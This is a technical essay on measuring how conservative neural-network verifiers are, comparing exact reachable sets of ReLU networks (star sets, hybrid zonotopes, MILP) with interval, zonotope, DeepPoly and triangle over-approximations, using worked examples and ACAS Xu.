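# Measuring how conservative neural-network verifiers are against exact reachable sets

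## Reachable sets, over-approximation and what an exact answer adds

Neural network verification is the branch of formal methods that tries to prove statements about a trained network for every input in some region. Such a region usually contains infinitely many points, so running the network on samples leaves some of them unchecked. Many verifiers instead compute a set that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce for those inputs. The set usually also contains outputs that the network cannot produce. Researchers call this excess "conservativeness", and a verifier whose set is too large fails to prove some true properties. The natural reference for measuring the excess is the exact set of outputs, which a computer can work out for small networks of one common type.

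That type is the feed-forward ReLU network. A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases and applies an activation function σ to every entry of the result, so layer i computes z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i). In a ReLU network, σ is max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer's output is called a neuron. Training fixes the weights and biases, after which the network is a function f from input vectors to output vectors.

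The input set X is the region over which a claim about the network must hold. It is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input, or more generally a polytope, a region defined by finitely many linear inequalities. The exact reachable set, f(X) = {f(x) : x ∈ X}, contains every output the network f produces for inputs in X and no others. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition. Because max(0, x) is linear on each side of zero, f is linear on each of finitely many pieces of X, so f(X) is a union of polytopes. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) derives this result layer by layer.

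A safety property specifies an unsafe region U that the outputs must avoid. The network is safe on X if f(X) and U do not intersect. Some writers instead specify the allowed region and check whether it contains f(X), which is equivalent when U is the complement of that region.

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how a verifier can overestimate a reachable set. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses this network to illustrate the solver of the same name. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output y is their sum, which equals |x|. If the input set X is the interval [−1, 1], the exact reachable set is [0, 1]. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately finds that each ranges over [0, 1] and concludes that their sum lies in [0, 2]. This is correct, since the interval contains every real output. But the calculation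 does not account for the two neurons never being positive at the same time, so the interval also includes values above 1, which the network cannot output for any x in X.

The interval [0, 2] is an over-approximation, which is a set that contains the exact reachable set and possibly more. An inner approximation is a set contained in the exact reachable set. Conservativeness is how far an over-approximation exceeds the exact reachable set, and an over-approximation with little excess is tight.

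### What an unknown verdict leaves open

Three different unsafe regions for the small network give three different situations.

| Unsafe region | Verdict from the exact set [0, 1] | Verdict from the over-approximation [0, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 2.5 | safe | safe |
| y ≥ 1.5 | safe | unknown |
| y ≥ 0.8 | violated | unknown |

If the over-approximation lies wholly outside the unsafe region, so does the exact set inside it, and the verifier has proved the property. This holds however loose the over-approximation is. For example, the excess between 1 and 2 does no harm when the unsafe region starts at 2.5. If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap may include real outputs or consist only of points added by the approximation. The set [0, 2] overlaps both y ≥ 1.5 and y ≥ 0.8, and the verifier cannot distinguish the two cases from that set alone, so its verdict is unknown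 for both. For y ≥ 1.5 the verdict is a false alarm, because the property holds but the set is too large to prove it. For y ≥ 0.8 the property is false, since the exact set extends to 1, so no tighter over-approximation could prove it.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a violated property as safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether a property is safe or violated. Liu and colleagues let a solver that over-approximates return "violated" whenever its set leaves the allowed region, but they note that the property may still hold, so "unknown" is the more accurate label. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), explains that the annual competition's files describe what a counterexample would look like. "Unsat" therefore means that no counterexample exists and the property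 is safe, while "sat" means the property is violated.

An exact answer can take an impractically long time to compute. Katz and colleagues proved that the decision problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Their solver is complete in theory, but it timed out on five of the aircraft-control queries in their evaluation. A timeout leaves the property undecided, as a loose over-approximation can, but it is not evidence that a set is loose.

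Random simulation can resolve some unknown verdicts. It often quickly finds an input that leads into the unsafe region, and one such input proves a violation. In the 2025 competition, the verifier NNV, from Vanderbilt University, began with such a search. If the search found nothing, NNV tried a loose over-approximation, then a tighter one, and finally exact analysis where the network allowed it, as its developers report in Kaulen and colleagues. The difficult cases are those where the search finds no counterexample and the over-approximation still overlaps the unsafe region, because the property may hold or the counterexample may just be hard to find.

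The percentage of properties a verifier proves is a poor measure of its conservativeness unless someone has first established how many of the properties are true. For example, Katz and colleagues checked one property on 36 networks and found that it was violated on 35 and held on one. A verifier that answered "unknown" on all 36 would have proved nothing, but it would have raised only one false alarm. If the property had held on 35 networks and failed on one, the same answers would have included 35 false alarms. The percentage proved is zero in both cases, so exact verdicts are needed to distinguish them.

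An exact reachable set can show which inputs violate a property, as well as whether any do. Every point where the set overlaps the unsafe region is an output that some input produces, and an algorithm that keeps track of the inputs can recover every input that leads to an unsafe output. In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019) did this for a property they wrote so that the network would fail it. Their exact set consisted of 421 pieces, 60 of which reached the unsafe region, and from those 60 they recovered the complete set of violating inputs. With an over-approximation, the same procedure would return some inputs that don't violate the property along with those that do.

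### The argument for exact analysis as a reference

Tran and colleagues also gave the standard argument for computing exact sets even when a faster approximation is available. The argument has two parts, one weaker than the other.

The first part of the argument is that without an exact result nobody can say how good an over-approximation is. This is close to a matter of logic, and it holds. Some comparison is still possible. If one method returns [0, 2] for the small network and another returns [0, 1.5], the second is tighter. Running the network on sampled inputs also helps, because the outputs form an inner approximation. If a sample reaches 0.9, the exact upper end lies between 0.9 and 1.5, so the second method's upper bound is at most 0.6 too high. But that bound could also be exact, and ranking approximations against each other cannot show how much of the 0.6 is excess.

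The second part concerns network size. Tran and colleagues write that a method already too conservative on small or medium networks will "potentially produce huge conservative results" on networks with many layers and thousands of neurons, because the error accumulates over layers. This is plausible because each layer receives an enlarged set from the previous layer, so the verifier computes wider ranges for that layer's neurons. A ReLU neuron is unstable if its input can be both negative and positive over the input set, and many approximation methods lose precision at these neurons. Wider ranges make more neurons appear unstable, and each of them adds more error.

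However, the excess does not always grow as more layers are added. Suppose the small network had one more neuron, computing max(0, y − 3). The exact set [0, 1] and the over-approximation [0, 2] would both give the single value 0, so the excess would vanish. If the extra neuron computed 10y instead, the excess would grow from a length of 1 to a length of 10, although the ratio between the two sets would stay the same. In a real network, the change in the excess depends on the network's weights, its training and the size of the input set. The 2019 experiments did not track one method's error through networks of increasing depth with an exact set at each step. The aircraft networks used to compare reachable sets all have the same number of layers. The claim that looseness on small networks predicts greater looseness on large ones is therefore a conjecture, and it is hard to test because exact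 sets are hardest to obtain for large networks.

### Three kinds of ground truth

Ground truth here means a correct answer known independently of the verifier under test. It need not be the whole reachable set, and for larger networks it rarely is.

The full reachable set is the most informative kind of exact answer. It shows where an over-approximation is too large and by how much, and users can check any number of properties against it for the same input set without rerunning the analysis.

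The exact bound in a direction c is the largest value that the weighted sum c·y of the outputs takes over the input set, M(c) = max {c·y : y ∈ f(X)}. In the small network, with c = 1, the exact bound is 1 and the verifier's bound is 2, so the gap in that direction is 1. The exact bound also decides every property whose unsafe region has the form c·y ≥ t, because the network is safe exactly when t > M(c). Complete verifiers can compute exact bounds, and *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes how to extend these verifiers from yes-or-no questions to optimisation. The reachable set is a union of polytopes and can have dents and holes, but exact bounds, even in every direction, determine only its convex hull, the smallest convex region containing it.

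A safe or violated verdict is the least informative kind of exact answer. It settles one property and shows whether a verifier that answered "unknown" raised a false alarm or was right not to prove the property. It doesn't show how far the verifier's set extends beyond the exact one. If the property holds, a verifier whose set barely overlaps the unsafe region and one whose set covers it entirely have each raised one false alarm. Even these verdicts are scarce. Kaulen and colleagues write that the ground truth of an instance in the competition is generally not known in advance.

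Repeated verdicts from a verifier can be used to estimate a number. Katz and colleagues tested whether an input change of at most δ could alter a network's decision, using different values of δ. For one test point, they found that the largest harmless δ was between 0.025 and 0.05, and further queries would have narrowed this interval to any desired width.

### Two recurring test problems

Much of the evidence on conservativeness comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the system's decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about memory on certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues describe the replacement that engineers explored, an array of 45 ReLU networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs:

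- the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder),
- the angle at which the intruder lies,
- the intruder's heading,
- the speed of the aircraft itself,
- the speed of the intruder.

Two other quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, take only a few fixed values, and there is one network for each combination. Every network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The outputs are scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

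The original paper defined ten properties. Property 3, which Tran and colleagues call property 2, covers an intruder directly ahead and approaching. In their version, the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the angle to the intruder is within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, the aircraft is flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. Under these conditions, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. The input set is a box, and the unsafe region is the polytope on which that score is less than or equal to each of the other four.

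The ACAS Xu networks come from a real engineering problem, and with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons each, they are small enough for exact analysis on many properties. They are still in use, and the 2025 competition included 186 ACAS Xu instances (four properties on all 45 networks and six properties on one network each), with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished.

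The other recurring problem is the local robustness of image classifiers. A network is locally robust at a correctly classified image if the label stays the same whenever each pixel changes by at most δ. The input set is again a box, with one dimension per pixel, and the unsafe region consists of all outputs in which some wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. Researchers often look instead for the certified radius, the largest δ for which a verifier can prove that the label stays the same. A conservative verifier reports a radius smaller than the true one.

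These input sets have far more dimensions than those of ACAS Xu. MNIST images of handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels, which gives 784 inputs, and the CIFAR-100 classifiers in the 2025 competition have 3,072 inputs and millions of parameters. Tran and colleagues tried their exact method on five MNIST networks with a one-hour limit. It finished on the smallest, which has 140 neurons, and timed out on the other four.

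## How the exact reachable set is computed, and where that stops

A ReLU neuron is active if its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. An activation pattern lists which neurons of a network are active. Under a fixed pattern, each layer is an affine map (a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant vector), so the whole network is too.

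The inputs in a polytope X that produce a given activation pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polytope. The network is affine on this polytope, so its image is also a polytope. N neurons have at most 2^N activation patterns, so the exact reachable set is a union of at most 2^N polytopes. An exact algorithm has to find the patterns that occur in X and compute the image of each piece.

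### Splitting star sets

Tran and colleagues store each piece as a star set. A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v_1, …, v_m and a list of linear constraints on the coefficients, and it contains every point c + α_1v_1 + … + α_mv_m whose coefficients satisfy Cα ≤ d. Any bounded polytope can take this form. The algorithm works through the network layer by layer and applies the following steps to each star it receives:

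1. **Affine map.** The centre c becomes Wc + b and each basis vector v_i becomes Wv_i. The constraints on the coefficients stay the same, so this step needs only matrix multiplication.
2. **Bounds.** For each neuron, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest input over the star by linear programming, which optimises a linear expression under linear constraints.
3. **Split.** If a neuron's input is never negative, the star stays as it is. If the input is never positive, the algorithm sets that coordinate to zero. If the neuron is unstable, the algorithm cuts the star in two where the coordinate equals zero, which adds one constraint to each half.
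4. **Projection.** In the negative half, the algorithm sets the neuron's coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector. This flattens the half onto the plane where the coordinate is zero.
5. **Union.** The algorithm keeps both halves and moves on to the next neuron. The stars that remain after the last layer together form the exact reachable set.

In the small network that computes |x|, the input set [−1, 1] is a star with centre 0, one basis vector and one coefficient α between −1 and 1. The first affine map turns it into the points (α, −α), and both neurons are unstable. Splitting on the first neuron gives (α, −α) for α ≥ 0 and (0, −α) for α < 0. Splitting each of these on the second neuron gives four cases. One is empty, one is the single point (0, 0), and the other two are (α, 0) for positive α and (0, −α) for negative α. The output adds the two coordinates, which gives α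 for positive α, −α for negative α and 0 at the single point, so the union is [0, 1]. The shared coefficient α preserves the link between the two neurons that the interval calculation left out.

The same coefficients describe a piece of the input set and its image in the output set, so the algorithm can recover the inputs that lead to an unsafe output without inverting the network. It adds the unsafe region's inequalities to the output star's constraints, then applies the combined constraints to the original input star.

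The stars do not depend on each other, so they can be processed in parallel. On one ACAS Xu network, the analysis took 790 seconds on one processor core, 80 seconds on 10 cores and 31 seconds on 90 cores. The 17 combinations of network and property in that experiment each took between 6 seconds and about 25 minutes on 90 cores. On average, 95% of the time went to building the reachable set and the rest to checking it against the unsafe region.

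### Why there are far fewer pieces than the maximum

Each neuron can double the number of stars, so a network of N neurons can produce up to 2^N of them. For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, that is about 2 × 10^90. The network in the timing test produced 421. Tran and colleagues prove the maximum but only observe that the count is usually much smaller, so a new network is not guaranteed to stay far below the maximum.

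Several effects reduce the number of polytopes. Three of them appear in a network small enough to check by hand, from *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019). The network has two inputs between 0 and 2, three hidden ReLU neurons and two ReLU outputs. The inputs to the hidden neurons are 2x_1 + 0.5, x_1 − x_2 − 1 and x_1 + x_2 − 0.5. Three neurons could have eight activation patterns, but the first neuron is always active, which leaves four. Whenever the second neuron is active, x_1 exceeds x_2 by more than 1, so the third is active too, which rules out one more pattern. One of the three remaining polytopes lies inside another, so the algorithm deletes it, leaving two polytopes in the hidden layer's exact set.

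The number of inputs also limits how many patterns can occur. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron changes sign along a straight line, and n lines divide a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. Eight neurons can therefore have at most 37 of the 2^8 = 256 patterns. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight neurons in one hidden layer, which divide a square of inputs into only 16 regions.

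With d inputs, a layer of n neurons has at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) activation patterns. For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, with 50 neurons and five inputs, this maximum is about 2.4 million, whereas 2^50 is about 10^15. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum equals 2^n. The maximum is therefore 2^50 for a 50-neuron layer that takes the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as input. The actual count can stay low only if the input set is so small that most neurons are stable.

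### Polyhedra, hybrid zonotopes and integer programs

Star sets improved on an older exact method that stores each piece by its inequalities, Ax ≤ b. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* handles a layer of n neurons all at once, by going through all 2^n activation patterns. For each pattern, it intersects the incoming polyhedron with the pattern's inequalities and sets the inactive coordinates to zero. Tran, Musau and colleagues go through the neurons one at a time, so when a piece is empty, they can skip every pattern that branches from it.

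Both versions return the full reachable set, as the star method does, but they are slower than it. Finding the inequalities that describe a polyhedron's image under a weight matrix generally requires eliminating variables, whereas a star needs only a new centre and basis vectors. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, the polyhedral method reached its one-hour limit on seven of the 17 ACAS Xu cases, and the star method finished all of them.

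A hybrid zonotope stores the whole union in one object. An ordinary zonotope is the set of all sums of given vectors whose coefficients range over [−1, 1]. A hybrid zonotope also has binary coefficients, which are −1 or 1, and linear equations that the coefficients must satisfy. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one polytope, or the empty set if the equations have no solution.

In *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) start from a single neuron. The graph of max(0, x) over an interval [−a, a] consists of two line segments. They construct this graph by intersecting a parallelogram with two shifted copies of itself, and one binary coefficient selects the copy. A network of N neurons needs N binary coefficients, 4N continuous ones and 3N equations. The result describes all input-output pairs, so a user can intersect it with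 a new input set without rebuilding it.

This growth is linear, but the hybrid zonotope still contains the same large number of cases. For a network with two inputs and 40 neurons, Ortiz and colleagues found that 829 of the 2^40 (about a trillion) combinations satisfied the equations, one for each activation pattern that occurs. In a 12-neuron network, 32 of 4,096 did. A hybrid zonotope is quick to write down because these combinations don't have to be found until someone asks a question about the set.

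The construction also affects the size. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) splits the set at each unstable neuron, as the star method does, and rejoins the halves with a union. The union has the binary coefficients of both halves plus one. A set that starts with no binary coefficients has 1,023 after ten splits and unions, while the construction by Ortiz and colleagues would add ten for the same neurons.

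Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does not build a set at all. It optimises a linear expression under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding for a neuron with input v and output y. It uses an extra variable s, a switch z that is 0 or 1, and constants M⁺ and M⁻ large enough that v always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺:

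- v = y − s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- y ≤ M⁺(1 − z)
- s ≤ M⁻z

If z = 0, then s must be zero and y = v, so the neuron is active. If z = 1, then y must be zero and the neuron is inactive. With these constraints for every neuron, maximising c·y over the outputs gives the exact bound M(c), apart from the solver's numerical tolerance. The encoding needs finite constants, which a bounded input set guarantees. Liu and colleagues class NSVerify and MIPVerify as optimisation methods of this kind. If the objective is instead to find the smallest input change that produces a wrong label, the same constraints give the exact limit of local robustness.

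### Reading a bound or a volume from the result

Measuring conservativeness usually requires a number, such as the largest value of an output or the volume of the set. How much extra work it takes to compute that number depends on the method.

| Method | Ground truth it yields | Exact bound in a direction c | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star sets | full reachable set and the inputs behind each piece | one linear program per star, then the largest result | volume of every piece, corrected for overlaps |
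| Polyhedra | full reachable set | one linear program per polyhedron, then the largest result | volume of every piece, corrected for overlaps |
| Hybrid zonotope | full reachable set, with the pieces unlisted | one MILP | a list of the feasible binary combinations, then as for star sets |
| MILP | one exact bound or one verdict | the method's direct result, with a new MILP for each direction | not available |

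Computing bounds therefore takes fairly little computation once the pieces are known. The 421 stars require 421 small linear programs per direction. Volume is harder to compute because pieces from different inputs can cover the same outputs. In the |x| network, two pieces of length 1 have a union that is also of length 1, so adding their lengths would give twice the length of the exact set.

Flat pieces cause a different problem, because they have no area and a comparison of areas ignores them. In the network by Tran, Musau and colleagues, the exact output set consists of a triangle with corners (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2) and a line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 5). The segment is also easy to overlook. The paper gives the exact range of the second output as [1, 2], which is the range of the triangle alone, but its own sample input (1, 1) produces the output (0, 3), and calculating the range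 from the weights gives [1, 5].

The paper's fast method, which encloses each layer's set in a box, gives [0, 5] for this output. Its upper bound looks 3 too high compared with [1, 2], but it is exact compared with the correct range. Using an exact algorithm therefore doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, because someone still has to extract the reference number correctly.

### Limits set by complexity

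The NP-completeness result of Katz and colleagues concerns the yes-or-no question of whether any input in X produces an output in U, when linear inequalities define both regions. Sälzer and Lange accept the result but find flaws in the proof. To show that the problem belongs to NP, Katz and colleagues guess a suitable input and check it, but they don't limit the number of digits such an input might need, so the check might not be fast. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each neuron is on, which leaves a linear program to solve. They also repair the other half of the proof, which translates logical formulas into networks and has to make real-valued inputs behave like true or false.

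*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) first showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so exact analysis is hard even without depth. This hardness requires the number of inputs to grow. If that number is fixed, the binomial formula above limits a one-layer network to a polynomial number of regions, and an algorithm can check them all.

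Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit k, since there are at most 2^k linear programs to solve. A neuron already known to be stable doesn't increase the number of linear programs, so the limit only needs to apply to the unstable neurons.

Computing the full set can take longer than answering the yes-or-no question, because the set can have exponentially many pieces and writing them down takes exponential time. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* that computing f(X) exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Strictly, "NP-complete" applies only to decision problems, and the proofs cover only the yes-or-no question.

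A third party can also check an unsafe verdict more easily than a safe one. Anyone can confirm a violating input by running the network once. Deciding whether a network has no such input is co-NP-complete, and researchers know of no comparably short proof of safety that works in general. Yarbrough and colleagues prove co-NP-completeness for a related task, checking whether a ReLU network is a valid Lyapunov function. Such a function is used to prove that a system is stable. It is zero at the system's resting point, positive elsewhere, and never increases along the system's path.

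### How large a network exact analysis can handle

The computation needed depends more on the number of unstable neurons and inputs than on the network's total size, so a record size for 2025 or 2026 would be a poor guide to what is feasible. A network with a million neurons has a reachable set of one piece if the input set is so small that no neuron changes sign. Computing the same network's exact reachable set over a larger box may be far from feasible.

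Published experiments give some idea of the network sizes exact computation is feasible for. In 2019, the exact star method handled the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks but timed out at 250 neurons on MNIST networks, which have 784 inputs. These results reflect the software and hardware of 2019, so they are not today's limits.

Papers from 2026 describe a similar limit but don't express it as a number of neurons. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) uses the verifier NNV, whose exact star method also covers convolutional and batch-normalisation layers, and reports that the method is often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) still uses ACAS Xu as a test case. It notes that complete verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can find tighter or even exact reachable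 sets "given enough time". These verifiers use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, bounds each case and divides further only where the bounds are inconclusive. When checking a single property, this can avoid most of the activation patterns, so a complete verifier may decide the property on a network whose full reachable set is infeasible to compute.

Faster software helps, though less than the speed-ups suggest. Yarbrough and colleagues list the regions of a ReLU network by starting in one region and crossing its faces into the neighbouring ones. Different branches of the search can run in parallel, and they report that their method is more than 150 times as fast as competing tools. The exact reachable set can be computed from the regions and their affine maps. But if each additional unstable neuron doubles the work, a 150-fold speed-up allows only about seven more neurons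 in the same time. It allows more when the work grows more slowly, as it did on ACAS Xu.

### Smooth activations and feedback

The algorithms above also require a piecewise linear activation function. The proof by Sälzer and Lange that the decision problem is in NP covers any such function, not only ReLU. Sigmoid and tanh are curved, so they can't be split into a finite number of linear cases. For example, a network with one input x and the two outputs tanh(x) and tanh(2x) traces a curve that no finite union of polytopes can match. The exact range of a single neuron can still be computed from the two ends of its input interval, because tanh always increases. But a star set, a polyhedron or a hybrid zonotope can no longer represent the exact output set of a layer.

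Exact computation is also harder when a network controls a vehicle or machine, because the network's output changes the system's state, which then becomes its next input. The reachable set can still be computed exactly if the system is linear, the network uses ReLUs and the number of time steps is finite. Zhang and Xu prove that the set at each step is again a hybrid zonotope. In the construction by Ortiz and colleagues, each step adds one binary coefficient per neuron. With their 12-neuron controller, the set has 60 binary coefficients after five steps, although only eight combinations of their values satisfied the equations in the example.

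Exact reachability is undecidable for general nonlinear systems, meaning no algorithm can give a correct answer for every system. In *POLAR-Express*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues cite this result and state that it also holds for systems under neural control. Their tool therefore computes an over-approximation. It represents the network's output as a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval guaranteed to cover the error, and it accepts sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. For such systems, researchers generally have no exact set to compare the over-approximation with.

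Some algorithms give up exact analysis once there are too many pieces, even where it is possible in principle. Tran, Musau and colleagues run the exact method until the number of polyhedra passes a limit set by the user, then merge them into that many boxes and continue with those. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, whose size grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. To control that size, it keeps the exact ReLU graph for some of these neurons and replaces it with a triangle for those expected to have little effect on tightness. A higher limit generally brings the result closer to the exact set but takes more computation. Once an algorithm has merged or relaxed even one piece, its result is an over-approximation with an unknown excess and can no longer serve as the reference.

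## How over-approximation methods add outputs that cannot occur

Over-approximation methods keep one set per layer instead of splitting it at unstable neurons. They use a relaxation, which replaces the bent graph of max(0, v) with a larger region that is easier to describe. This region contains input-output pairs that no ReLU neuron can produce.

The two hidden values of the |x| network, before the output layer adds them, show the effect. For x in [−1, 1], these values are h_1 = max(0, x) and h_2 = max(0, −x). They are never both positive, so the exact set of pairs (h_1, h_2) is two segments of length 1, one along each axis, meeting at the origin.

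### Four relaxations of a single neuron

An unstable neuron has an input v between l and u, where l < 0 < u, and an output y = max(0, v). The straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope λ = u/(u − l). This line lies on or above the ReLU graph over the whole interval, and three of the four methods use it as their upper bound.

| Method | Constraints on y | Area of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 ≤ y ≤ u | u(u − l) |
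| Zonotope (DeepZ) | λv ≤ y ≤ λ(v − l) | −lu |
| DeepPoly | αv ≤ y ≤ λ(v − l), with α = 0 or α = 1 | u(u − l)/2 for α = 0, −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1 |
| Triangle (approximate star) | y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ λ(v − l) | −lu/2 |

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a neuron's relaxation error as the area between its linear bounds and the ReLU graph. For l = −1 and u = 1, the areas in the table are 2, 1, 1 and 0.5.

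Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. When a layer computes Wv + b, the new interval has midpoint W(l + u)/2 + b and half-width |W|(u − l)/2, where l and u are the limits of v and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The ReLU step then applies max(0, ·) to both limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) notes that this step gives the exact output interval of the ReLU but keeps no relation between its output and its input.

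DeepZ, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues present in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, uses zonotopes. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent a triangle, and DeepZ encloses the ReLU graph in a parallelogram. The output is y = λv + μ + με, where μ = −lu/(2(u − l)) and ε is a new coefficient in [−1, 1]. The parallelogram's lower edge is below zero when v is negative, so it includes negative outputs, which a ReLU can't produce.

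DeepPoly keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per neuron. To bound an output, it substitutes these expressions backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. The final expression is easy to minimise or maximise over a box of inputs. Baader and colleagues note that DeepPoly is mathematically identical to the CROWN method. For a ReLU whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the lower bound is a line through the origin with slope α. The usual rule picks the α that gives the smaller area between the bounds, which is 0 if u < −l and 1 if u > −l. Newer verifiers, such as α-CROWN, allow any α between 0 and 1 and tune it for each verification query.

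The triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU graph over [l, u], so no convex region for the pair (v, y) can be smaller. Tran and colleagues use it in their approximate star method. Each unstable neuron adds one coefficient and three constraints to the star, so a network of N neurons adds at most N coefficients and 3N constraints. This linear growth depends on keeping the extra coefficients. Rewriting every bound in terms of the network's inputs can produce exponentially many constraints as the depth increases. DeepPoly avoids this by dropping one of the two lower bounds, while the star method keeps both and has to solve linear programs to compute a range.

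### The two neurons under each method

With intervals, h_1 and h_2 each range over [0, 1], so the result is the unit square. It contains (1, 1), which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

With the triangle relaxation, the upper bounds are h_1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h_2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives h_1 + h_2 ≤ 1. Together with h_1 ≥ 0 and h_2 ≥ 0, this describes the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is the convex hull of the exact set.

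DeepZ has λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, so h_1 = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25ε_1 and h_2 = 0.25 − 0.5x + 0.25ε_2. These equations describe a hexagonal zonotope with centre (0.25, 0.25) and generators (0.5, −0.5), (0.25, 0) and (0, 0.25). It excludes (1, 1), because the x terms cancel in h_1 + h_2 and the sum is at most 1. However, it extends down to −0.5 in both coordinates, so its lower bound for h_1 is worse than the one from plain intervals. A method that keeps more relations between neurons therefore does not always give tighter bounds.

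DeepPoly's result depends on the slope α. With α = 0 for both neurons, the set of pairs is the same triangle as before. With α = 1 for both, it is a four-sided region with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron's relaxation has the same area with either slope, so the area rule doesn't favour either.

The slope 0 also has a disadvantage when a later layer uses x again. Suppose the hidden layer has another neuron, g = max(0, x + 1), which is always active and so equals x + 1. The smallest value of h_1 − g is −1. With α = 0, DeepPoly uses only h_1 ≥ 0 and computes a lower bound of −2. With α = 1, it uses h_1 ≥ x and computes the exact bound of −1, but its lower bound for h_1 alone is then −1 instead of 0. No single slope makes both bounds exact. The triangle relaxation gives both exactly, and so can a verifier that tunes α separately for each bound.

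### Where the excess comes from

The excess has three sources: lost dependence between neurons, the relaxation of each neuron, and the use of a convex set to cover a non-convex one. In the example, the part of the square above the line h_1 + h_2 = 1 comes from lost dependence, since each interval is exact on its own. The negative values in the hexagon come from the relaxation of each neuron. The interior of the triangle remains even with the tightest convex set of pairs, because the exact set is two segments and any convex set that contains both also contains the points between them.

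Excess from one layer can create more in the next. For example, suppose a second layer has a neuron z = max(0, h_1 + h_2 − 1). Its input is |x| − 1, which is never positive, so z is always 0. Interval analysis gives h_1 + h_2 − 1 the range [−1, 1], so it treats the neuron as unstable and gives z the range [0, 1]. DeepZ, DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation all bound h_1 + h_2 above by 1, so they treat z as inactive and add no excess.

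Wider limits also enlarge the relaxation of neurons that really are unstable. The triangle relaxation has area −lu/2, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on the neuron's input, so if over-approximation in earlier layers doubles both limits, the area quadruples.

The approximate star method finds its limits by linear programming, which takes much of its running time on wide layers. The relaxed star, a variant in the verifier NNV, solves these linear programs for only some of the neurons and computes wider limits for the others from the separate range of each coefficient. If it skips the linear programs for z, it gets the same limits as the interval method, −1 and 1, and relaxes the neuron with z ≤ (h_1 + h_2)/2. The star still contains the constraint h_1 + h_2 ≤ 1, so the final range of z is [0, 0.5]. This is half as wide as the interval result, but the full approximate star would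 return 0.

Lost dependence also affects methods that use linear bounds. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, distinguish "geometric loss", which comes from enclosing the inputs of a layer's neurons in a larger, simpler set, from "functional loss", which comes from restricting the linear bounds over that set. α-CROWN builds its bounds over a box. Once its slopes are tuned, it has no functional loss over that box, so its excess at a layer comes from the box. For h_1 and h_2, the inputs x and −x lie on one diagonal of the square [−1, 1]², but the linear bounds have to hold on the entire square.

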